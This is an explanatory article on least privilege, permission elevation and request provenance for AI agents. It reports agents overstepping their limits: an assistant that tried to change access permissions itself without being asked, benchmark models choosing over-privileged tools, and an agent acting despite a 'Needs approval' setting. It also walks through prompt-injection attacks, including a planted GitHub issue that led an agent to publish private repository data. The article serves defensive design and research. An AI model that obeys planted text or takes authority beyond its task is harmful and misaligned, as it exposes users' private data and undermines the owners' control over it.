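# Least privilege, permission elevation and the provenance of requests in AI agents

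## What do least privilege and permission elevation mean for an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions the current job requires. Permission elevation is the practice of obtaining further permissions for a particular purpose, and usually giving them up afterwards. Engineers developed both for ordinary programs decades before anyone applied them to AI agents. An agent here is a language model combined with software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or running a command. Both practices matter for agents because the harm an agent can do depends on what its tools can reach.

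### How a request becomes an effect

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the software around the model passes it on with a description of each available tool. The model can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing structured text that names the tool and the values to give it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again, until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call. For example, if a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file, the agent searches the emails, retrieves some of them and writes the summary to disk.

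A tool call to an outside service usually needs a credential, a secret such as a password or an access token that the service accepts as proof of authority. GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code in "repositories", issues such tokens. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token gives whoever uses it the owner's permissions, less any limits the owner has placed on it. GitHub checks the token when a request arrives, but has no access to the conversation that led to the request.

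Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues of one public GitHub repository. An issue is a discussion thread for reporting a bug or requesting a feature, and almost anyone with an account can open one on a public repository. The assistant reaches GitHub through GitHub's own tool server, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The developer set this up months ago with a "classic" token, the older of GitHub's two kinds, and ticked `repo`, one of the broad bundles of permissions that GitHub calls scopes. This is easy to do, because GitHub's installation notes for the server list `repo` under their advice to grant minimum scopes, even though GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes it as full read and write access to public and private repositories.

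| | What the summary needs | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | One, which is public | Every repository the developer can reach, including private ones and those of employers |
| Issues | Read | Read and write |
| Code | Nothing | Read and write |
| Collaborators, invitations, webhooks (automatic messages to outside servers) | Nothing | Read and write |
| Duration | A few minutes | Until an expiry date, if the developer set one |

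The middle column is even shorter than it looks, because a classic token with no scopes can read public information, which is all this task requires. If the repository were private, the developer could use GitHub's newer "fine-grained" token, select only that repository and add only "Issues: Read", the permission GitHub lists for reading issues. Even that token could read every public repository on the site, so its access would never exactly match what the task needs.

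### Permissions and effective authority

A permission is authorisation to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of one repository. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses, uses the term similarly, contrasting permission to read with permission to write. A grant is a policy decision that gives an agent one or more permissions. The baseline is the set of permissions an agent holds before it asks for more, and an elevation is a grant beyond the baseline, usually for a limited time or a single use. In the GitHub example, the developer made one grant months ago, which set the baseline so broad that the assistant will rarely need to ask for an elevation.

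An agent's effective authority is broader than its list of permissions. It includes everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through tools and credentials within its reach. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difference by asking whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access to the file, can change the rule about who has access, can change the rule about who may change that rule, and so on. Christodorescu and colleagues report a recent instance involving Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could edit its own settings file, and an attacker's text could lead it to add commands to the list of those that ran automatically.

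The same gap exists in the GitHub example. GitHub's server reads a classic token's scopes and hides the tools they do not cover (GitHub, 2026). Users can also switch on individual tools (GitHub, 2025), so the developer could enable `issue_read` and leave out `issue_write`. This limits the calls the model can make through the server, but the token keeps all its permissions. If the assistant can also run commands on the developer's machine and finds the token in a configuration file, it can use it to contact GitHub directly.

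### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue first that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, and only then turn to misuse. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

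Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of what is allowed will tend to block something legitimate, and somebody will complain, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden will tend to let something through, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from this that the system must have a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

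The last of the four, separation of privilege, is the principle that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. When an agent needs approval for an action, the person or automated reviewer who approves it holds the second key. Approval doesn't protect against a misleading text that can persuade both the agent and the approver.

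Saltzer and Schroeder presented all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and least privilege in particular assumes that somebody knows what the job is. A phone app's developer knows this, because they build the app for a fixed purpose and pick its permissions in advance, and an analyst can compare those permissions with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed purpose. An agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab (a service much like GitHub) should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If it is then told to summarise the issue, it needs a different set of permissions. They observe that in practice an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whatever the task. The alternative is to grant few permissions at the start and provide a way to ask for more.

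### Elevation in ordinary computing

The familiar model for permission elevation is `sudo`, a command on Linux and similar systems. An ordinary account on these systems cannot change system files, while the superuser account, root, can do nearly anything. `sudo` lets a person work in the ordinary account and run a single command with root's authority.

The person types `sudo` in front of the command. The program identifies the user from the operating system's own record and checks a policy, by default the file `/etc/sudoers`, which lists who may run which commands and as whom. It then normally asks for a password. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the manual for that file, specifies the user's own password, so people who share a machine don't need to share the root password. If the checks pass, the command runs with the extra authority. By default the system logs the attempt, successful or not.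 In the terms above, the ordinary account is the baseline and the single command is the elevation.

After a user enters the correct password, sudo's default policy lets them run further commands in the same terminal for five minutes without another prompt, according to the manual page *sudo(8)*. This is convenient, but it relies on the kind of remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Time-limited elevations for agents involve the same trade-off. A sudo policy can also allow more than intended. For example, a rule that names a command without specifying arguments lets the user run it with any arguments.

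For agents, the more important limitation is that the password shows that the user is present and willing, but not where the command came from. Somebody who copies a command from a web forum and puts `sudo` in front of it will pass every check, no matter who wrote the command or why.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage with authority it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned source code into something a machine could run, kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the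 compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

No check failed. Hardy argues that the fault arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to name such files, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could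 not have given it one.

The assistant with the GitHub token is in much the same position as the compiler, and arguably a worse one. All its authority comes from the developer, but anyone who opens an issue can write text that influences how it uses that authority.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, in order to steer it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which the attacker sent the victim a message containing a hidden prompt. When the victim asked for a summary, Copilot followed the prompt's instructions to find private data, such as other emails, and encode it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Copilot needed no permission elevation, because it could already read the victim's mail.

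Conventional computers partly solve the equivalent problem. The operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so data an attacker writes there will not run as code. A language model has no such marking. It receives the developer's request, the tool descriptions and the text of every issue as a single stream, and computes its next output from all of it. Software can label the parts, and companies train models to rank the user's instructions above those found in tool results. But the labels are themselves more input, and training makes the model likely but not certain to follow them. Christodorescu and colleagues class these defences as best-effort heuristics and cite attacks that got past them. In their example, a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

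Perfect labels would not solve the problem either. People want agents to act on what they read, for example by learning a tool from its documentation or by reading a second issue when the first depends on it. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data would be safer but much less useful. Data can also mislead a model without containing instructions. If a tool's description includes an example call with bad values, the model may copy them. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this unavoidable in principle, since output that draws on data must reflect the data.

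### Untrusted content and provenance

Untrusted content is text or data that the agent reads but whose author has no authority to instruct it. A careful bug report from a well-meaning stranger is as untrusted as a malicious one, because the term refers to the author's authority and not their honesty. Provenance is the record of which sources a request, a file or a value came from. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a system called ADEPT that kept a crude record of this kind fifty years ago. It tracked the secrecy level of all the data used to create a file and labelled the file with the highest level.

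An instruction's provenance helps an agent judge whether to follow it, which the content alone cannot settle. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an injection differs from a legitimate change of plan in where the text that prompted the change came from and how far the change goes. They add that the source is hard to establish in current agents, whereas a browser usually loads each script from an explicit address.

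Suppose the developer replaces the broad token with one that can only read issues. Partway through the job, the assistant asks for permission to post a comment on the repository. The developer may have wanted the summary posted there, or one of the issues may have contained a sentence telling AI assistants to post something. The request can specify the same tool, repository and permission in either case. With the broad token, the assistant could have posted the comment without asking. It could also have copied text from a private repository into the comment, which is the pattern of an attack researchers have reported against such a token.

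## Why should an agent start with few permissions?

An agent should start with few permissions because an attacker can steer it, it can make mistakes on its own, and no known defence makes the underlying model immune to either. When something goes wrong, the agent's effective authority limits the damage it can do. Authority that the task doesn't need therefore only adds to the possible loss.

Suppose an agent goes wrong during a task with probability *p*, and the worst loss it could cause with effective authority *A* is *L(A)*. The expected loss is then roughly at most *p* × *L(A)*. Better training and filtering reduce *p*, while removing permissions reduces *L(A)*. An owner who doesn't know *p* can still start to reduce *L(A)* by listing what the agent's credentials let it access.

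Restricting an agent's permissions limits only the harm the agent can do directly. A false summary from the agent might still lead a user to do something harmful with their own authority.

### An attack through a public GitHub issue

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that closely resembles the case of the coding assistant with the broad GitHub token. Two researchers at the company, which sells security tools for agents, attacked a demonstration account that had a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They opened an issue on the public repository, which Willison quotes in a note on the attack, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The researchers wrote that the project was amazing and that it was a pity its author was not better known. To fix this, they proposed reading the introductory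 file of every repository the author had and adding a chapter about the author.

The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, then the private repositories, and opened a public pull request (a proposed change to a repository's files) on the Pacman project. The pull request included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary.

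| What the agent did | Authority it used | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the open issues | Read issues in one public repository | Yes |
| Collected personal information | Read files in private repositories | No |
| Opened the pull request | Write to the public repository | No |

Removing either of the last two permissions would have stopped the attack, because the agent needed access to the private repositories to get the secrets and write access to publish them through GitHub. Invariant Labs stress that GitHub's server had no bug to fix. The app asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

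Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count about 40 tools available with such a token in the server's August 2026 release, 16 of which can write. Summarising one repository's issues takes two read-only tools. They conclude that a fine-grained token restricted to reading that repository would have prevented the attack. The issue might still have misled the model, but the agent could not have carried out the issue's instructions.

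As a demonstration, this shows that the attack is possible and not how often anyone attempts it.

### Mistakes without an attacker

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request. Nobody had told it to, and there was no malicious text for a filter to catch.

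This is one person's account of one test of an unnamed product, but Vuppala's remedy is a useful illustration. The agent gets a connection that can check who has access but cannot change it. A separate service makes the changes after approval, using a credential that the agent never sees. The application then rejects the agent's call to change access, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to it.

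*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily agents use more authority than they need. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, consists of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and education. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. A lower-privilege tool does this through the normal personnel system, while a higher-privilege tool writes directly to the database and bypasses the usual validation.

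The lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent has five turns in which it can retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Errors made this choice much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

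A separate team, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), reran the benchmark on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They found rates from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The five larger models ranked in the same order as in the original. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9%, against 55.9% in the original, so I would not put much weight on any one model's exact figure.

 

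When the two Qwen3 models ran the same scenarios without any errors, they used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of cases, so most of their over-privileged choices were reactions to failure. The benchmark's measure leaves out agents that try each of the three lower-privilege tools once and then move to a higher one, although a second attempt at any of the three would have worked. Counting every use of a higher-privilege tool raises Kimi K2.5's rate from 18.0% to 87.3%.

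One result suggests that authority an agent doesn't need may still help it finish tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a higher-privilege tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 99.4%, mostly with higher-privilege tools. Retrying the lower-privilege tools would have worked as well, but an agent facing an error can't be sure of that. Real tasks are also messier than these simulations, where the higher-privilege tool is never necessary and never fails.

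### Can training make the model safe enough?

Broad permissions would matter much less if a model could reliably ignore planted instructions and always choose the least powerful tool that would do the job. Meta's developer guidance, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), describes prompt injection, the attack that plants such instructions, as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". The security blog mbgsec (2025) quotes this passage with approval and adds that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still say the problem can be fixed. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) wrote that nobody knew how to prevent such attacks with complete reliability, and that a product that catches 95% of them would get a failing grade in web security.

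An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a guard that misses 1% of attacks has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component that behaves probabilistically. Meta and Willison were writing in 2025, and later models may well resist more attacks, but the argument for few permissions holds as long as some attacks still succeed.

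Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably make them more careful about privilege. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a form of safety training for agents. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training that directly targeted least privilege did better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

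Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues told the models to prefer minimal permissions and labelled each tool with its level of privilege. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without using a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, it either didn't finish or used more authority than it needed. An owner who withholds the higher-privilege tools doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid them.

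### How much authority goes unused

Most organisations already grant far more access than their workers use. The security companies Oso and Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, and Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) reports that the workers used 4% of them over 90 days. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, the figure was 17% among users who took some action, so inactive users explain only part of the gap.

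Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite two earlier measurements that aren't limited to office workers. Microsoft reported in 2023 that identities across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions. Koishybayev and colleagues found in 2022 that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) had more privileges than they needed.

None of these studies measured AI agents, and Oso, Cyera and Microsoft all sell products for controlling access. Some unused permissions may also be necessary, since somebody may need them once a year. The figures are still a reasonable guide to the access an agent receives when it works through an employee's account. The employee may never notice most of that access, but an attacker can instruct the agent to use any of it.

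Agents also accumulate more authority than they need. Microsoft (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves looking. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants broader access than the new job requires and rarely revisits the decision. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, in which 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. These are self-reports, and an agent can exceed the permissions its owner intended while staying within those the owner granted.

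### Why combinations matter

Checking permissions one at a time can miss the main danger, which comes from combining them. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, because each step depends on one of them.

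GitHub's server provided all three in the Invariant Labs attack. More often, users assemble the combination themselves from separate tools. External communication is especially easy to overlook because, as Willison points out, a tool that only loads an image or displays a link can carry data to an attacker. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, where each connection looks low-risk by itself. In terms of the inequality, the possible loss from two permissions together can be much larger than the sum of the possible losses from each alone.

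Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task requires all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because "change state" covers deleting or altering things as well as leaking them.

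Conffab (2025) describes the accompanying diagram, which labels every pair of properties "Safe". That seems to overstate their safety, because an agent that reads strangers' issues and can edit a public project could sabotage the project without seeing any private data, unless its owner treats the project as a sensitive system. The rule itself is worded more carefully, as a way to avoid only "the highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

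Combinations can also build up over time. After an agent reads a private file, the contents remain in the model's input even if the owner withdraws permission to read it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore propose labelling any session that has handled private data and keeping the label until the system discards the agent's whole context. Invariant Labs suggest a simpler rule for GitHub, that an agent can use only one repository per session. This rule would have stopped their attack at the first private repository.

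### The objection from flexibility

Useful agents often need the combinations that these rules discourage. Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three properties just from its basic functions, which are reading new messages from various senders, searching the existing inbox and sending replies.

A more general problem is that an agent has no fixed purpose, so the fourth step of the argument is hard to apply in advance. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a working day with the GitHub assistant in which the user first wants a summary of issues, then a fix for a failing build, which means writing code, and then perhaps something in another repository. Permissions that fit only the first task make the second fail, and permissions that cover every task are nearly as broad as those of the classic token. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users tend to describe tasks incompletely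 and expect the agent to work out the rest, so even setting permissions separately for each task involves guessing what the task requires.

Narrow permissions also mean more interruptions. When an agent lacks a permission it needs, either the task fails or the user gets a prompt, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa expect users to approve broad increases so that they can get on with their work. A strict baseline could then lead to the same broad access and annoy users as well. In ToolPrivBench, agents that met errors became more likely to choose powerful tools. If a refusal has a similar effect, tightening permissions could make an agent more likely to look for a way around them, which is dangerous when its effective authority is wider than its owner realises.

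These are good reasons to doubt that a fixed, minimal set of permissions will work for a general-purpose agent, but weaker reasons to grant it every permission at the start. Wu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that permissions are indispensable for user control, but that conventional ways of managing them don't suit agents.

The usual proposal is to give an agent few permissions at first and more on request. Microsoft recommends a minimal baseline. When the work requires more, the agent should get a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, then return automatically to the baseline. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa add an envelope, which the agent's owner sets in advance, and a ceiling that rules out certain combinations of permissions regardless of the request. The owner then has to predict only the outer limits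 of what the agent might reasonably do, rather than every task.

Letting an agent request more permissions weakens the guarantee that a fixed baseline provides. The worst loss then depends on everything the agent could obtain by asking, and an agent under an attacker's influence can ask too. In a simulation by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, which uses invented parameters, an agent reads a malicious issue and begins requesting access to one private repository a minute. It obtains read access to eight before the automatic limits stop it. The permission ceiling prevents it from publishing what it found, because the session already combines untrusted content with private data.

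Time limits don't fully restore the guarantee either. They reduce how long an attacker can use a permission, but Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend requiring approval for each use of anything irreversible, or forbidding it. This will delay some legitimate work and prevent some of it entirely.

The baseline may also grow over time. If an agent keeps requesting the same permission, making it permanent is a sensible way to save time, but a series of such additions can recreate the excess permissions that the owner wanted to avoid. And if the approver agrees to every request, the agent can obtain every permission in the envelope, and the small baseline achieves little beyond a record of when the agent asked.

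## How is the starting set of permissions chosen and enforced?

An agent's starting permissions depend first on whose account it uses. Many agents use their user's account, as the coding assistant does when it uses the developer's GitHub token. An agent can instead have its own account, with permissions that an administrator grants separately. Microsoft recommends a separate account with a named owner and a written purpose, and observes that teams often fail to establish whether their agents use the user's account, their own, or a mixture of the two.

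### Borrowed and separate identities

| | The agent borrows its user's account | The agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everything the user can reach, unless the credential narrows it | Whatever an administrator grants, regardless of who is asking |
| Audit | The service's log shows the user's name | The log shows the agent's name, but perhaps not who asked it to act |
| Accountability | The user appears responsible for actions they may never have seen | The owner answers for the agent's permissions, but somebody still has to record who requested the task |
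| Shutting it down | Cancelling the credential may also break the user's other tools | An administrator can disable the agent without affecting anybody else |

Michael Scott, security chief of the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent should have less access than its user, even when the user is fully entitled to the data. He reasons that an agent may do the task in a way nobody considered when granting the user's access.

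A separate account solves only part of the audit problem. As Scott points out, a log entry showing that a service account opened a sensitive file doesn't show who authorised this or why. Microsoft therefore recommends logging the agent's identity and role, the resource, the action, the user the agent was acting for, and an identifier that links all the calls in one job.

A separate account can also make the agent a confused deputy. Suppose a personnel agent can read every salary in a company and any employee can ask it questions. If an employee who isn't allowed to see the chief executive's pay asks about it, the salary database will still accept the agent's query, because the agent has permission to make it.

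Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, deals with this by taking the intersection of three sets:

permissions for this run = what the task needs ∩ what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do

The owner of the data can then add restrictions. An employee who can see only their own salary would get an agent that can see only that salary. The agent's credential can name both the user and the agent acting for them. OAuth, the protocol that many services use to give one application limited access to an account at another, supports such tokens through an extension called Token Exchange.

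### A permission set for one role

Here is what a permission set might look like for an agent whose only job is to summarise the issues of one repository.

| | Issue summariser |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, acting for the developer who started the run |
| Operations | List issues; read an issue and its comments |
| Resource | The repository `acme/website` |
| Limits | Open issues only; at most 100 per run; network connections only to GitHub and the model's provider |
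| Expiry | When the run ends, or after 15 minutes if that is sooner |
| Everything else | Denied, including reading code, opening other repositories, posting comments, running commands and starting other agents |

The agent needs no permission to deliver the summary, because it returns the summary to the developer as text.

No single mechanism enforces all of these lines. A fine-grained GitHub token can prevent an agent from writing, but not from reading other public repositories, so the software that runs the tool calls has to check the repository's name, count the issues and stop after 15 minutes.

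*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which least privilege applies. A designer can restrict which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, what arguments it may supply, how much of the output reaches the model, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. The table above leaves out the fourth level, restricting output. If the issues contain customers' email addresses, for instance, the software could remove the addresses before the model reads the text.

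### Who decides what goes into the set?

An administrator can write the permissions for a role in advance. Microsoft suggests basing roles on small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than on teams or job titles, and using separate roles for reading and writing. In Silverlock's version, an administrator writes a template once for each kind of task, and every run of that task gets a fresh copy. This suits agents that do repetitive work, such as the issue summariser, better than general assistants.

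A user can choose the permissions, either by picking from a list ("Always allow", "Allow once") or by describing in ordinary language what the agent may do. A description is easier to write than a formal rule, but software can't check it directly, so in practice another language model usually translates it into rules that software can check.

The remaining possibility is for a model to predict the permissions from the task. It should do this before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which the model predicts what the task will require before it can see the repository's text or the tools' output. Ordinary software then turns the prediction into a limit for the whole task, and any sub-agent gets its authority from within that limit. This order protects the prediction from planted text, but not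 from an ambiguous request or from an attacker's text that the user pastes into the request.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research systems that let permissions differ from user to user. It excludes systems in which a developer sets one policy for everybody, so it mainly covers the second and third approaches. It classifies each system by how the user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from that policy, and how it enforces those rules.

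Of the 21 systems, five give the user no way to specify a policy and rely entirely on prediction, six accept policies in natural language, and five offer a fixed list of options. The rest use security labels, structured rules or, in one case, any program the user writes. Twelve of the 21 enforce their rules deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always leads to the same decision.

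Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in particular: little work for the user, a formally defined policy and deterministic enforcement. Each system has at least one, but none fully achieves all three. No system formally verifies that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission later.

They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. The agents mostly asked the user to approve actions as they arose or relied on a model to review them. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the researchers had set that action to "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent could open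 Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

Commercial agents change quickly, and the researchers could observe these agents only from the outside. But the findings still give owners good reason to test a permission setting before relying on it.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. It also specifies what happens to a blocked call, which can stop the agent, notify the user or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. Written loosely in Progent's notation, most of the issue summariser's permission set takes two rules:

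```
allow list_issues when { owner == "acme" and repo == "website"
                         and state == "open" }
allow issue_read  when { owner == "acme" and repo == "website" }
```

When the agent makes a call, the checker does the following:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules, and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tests the "allow" rules, and lets the call through if one matches.
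4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

This check doesn't use a model. But its conditions refer only to the call's arguments, so these rules can't express the limit of 100 issues per run, which needs a counter elsewhere.

In Progent, a model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, a model that sees the result proposes a new policy. An attacker's text could influence this proposal, so Progent compares it with the old policy before using it.

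Let *A(P)* be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, meaning that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. If *P′* allows any new call, it is an expansion and has to wait for approval. Progent tells the two apart by using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to search for a call that *P′* allows and *P* blocks. Listing every possible call is not feasible because an argument can be any text.

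Suppose the repository has three open issues, numbered 12, 15 and 31. Once the agent has listed them, the model could propose restricting `issue_read` to those numbers, and Progent would accept this at once. If issue 15 then refers to a file in a private repository and the model proposes a rule allowing access to it, the solver will detect that the rule permits a new call, and Progent will hold the change. It will do so whether an attacker or a helpful colleague wrote the reference, because the solver compares only the permissions, not the reasons for them.

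Shi and colleagues use the term monotonic confinement to mean that an agent's permissions can shrink but never grow between approvals. This doesn't guarantee that the initial permissions were narrow, so a policy that starts too broad can stay that way.

In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence. Progent's initial policy alone reduced this to 2.5%. With updates switched on and every expansion approved automatically, the rate was 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

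Approving every update was safer than never updating the policy, probably because only 6% of the updates expanded the agent's permissions and the rest removed ones it no longer needed. Conditions on tool arguments also seem to matter. A simpler defence that removes whole tools before the agent starts did worse on both attacks and legitimate tasks, since it has to either block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

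Shi and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 0% when a person reviews the initial policy and each expansion. They assume the reviewer understands security and rejects malicious additions, so this result is an upper limit on what review could achieve and doesn't show how ordinary users would behave. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 6.8% of the attacks without a defence and 0.5% with Progent.

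The AgentDojo tests also allowed a group of non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, so they are weak evidence of how well a generated policy restricts reading. Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks, in which planted text persuades a travel agent to recommend the wrong hotel.

### MiniScope: the smallest sufficient permissions

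Progent relies on a model to judge which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them. The agent submits a plan listing its intended calls, and a solver finds the minimal set of OAuth scopes that allows them all. Each scope covers a group of methods, which are the individual operations a service offers to other programs. MiniScope takes these groups from each service's public documentation.

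Let *x* be 1 for a scope that MiniScope requests and 0 for one it doesn't. The problem is then:

- minimise the sum of cost × *x* over all scopes
- so that, for every call in the plan, at least one requested scope allows it

Each scope carries a penalty equal to the number of methods it allows. Choosing the scopes is an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly at this size.

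In an invented example, a calendar service has eight methods and four scopes, and the user wants the agent to give the calendar's name and list this week's events.

| Scope | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read the calendar's name; read its sharing settings | 2 |
| B | List events; read guest lists | 2 |
| C | Read the calendar's name; list events; delete events | 3 |
| D | All eight methods | 8 |

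MiniScope represents the four choices as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and minimises 2*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 8*d*. Reading the name requires *a* + *c* + *d* ≥ 1, and listing events requires *b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 1. Scopes A and B together give a total of 4, C alone gives 3 and D alone gives 8, so MiniScope selects C.

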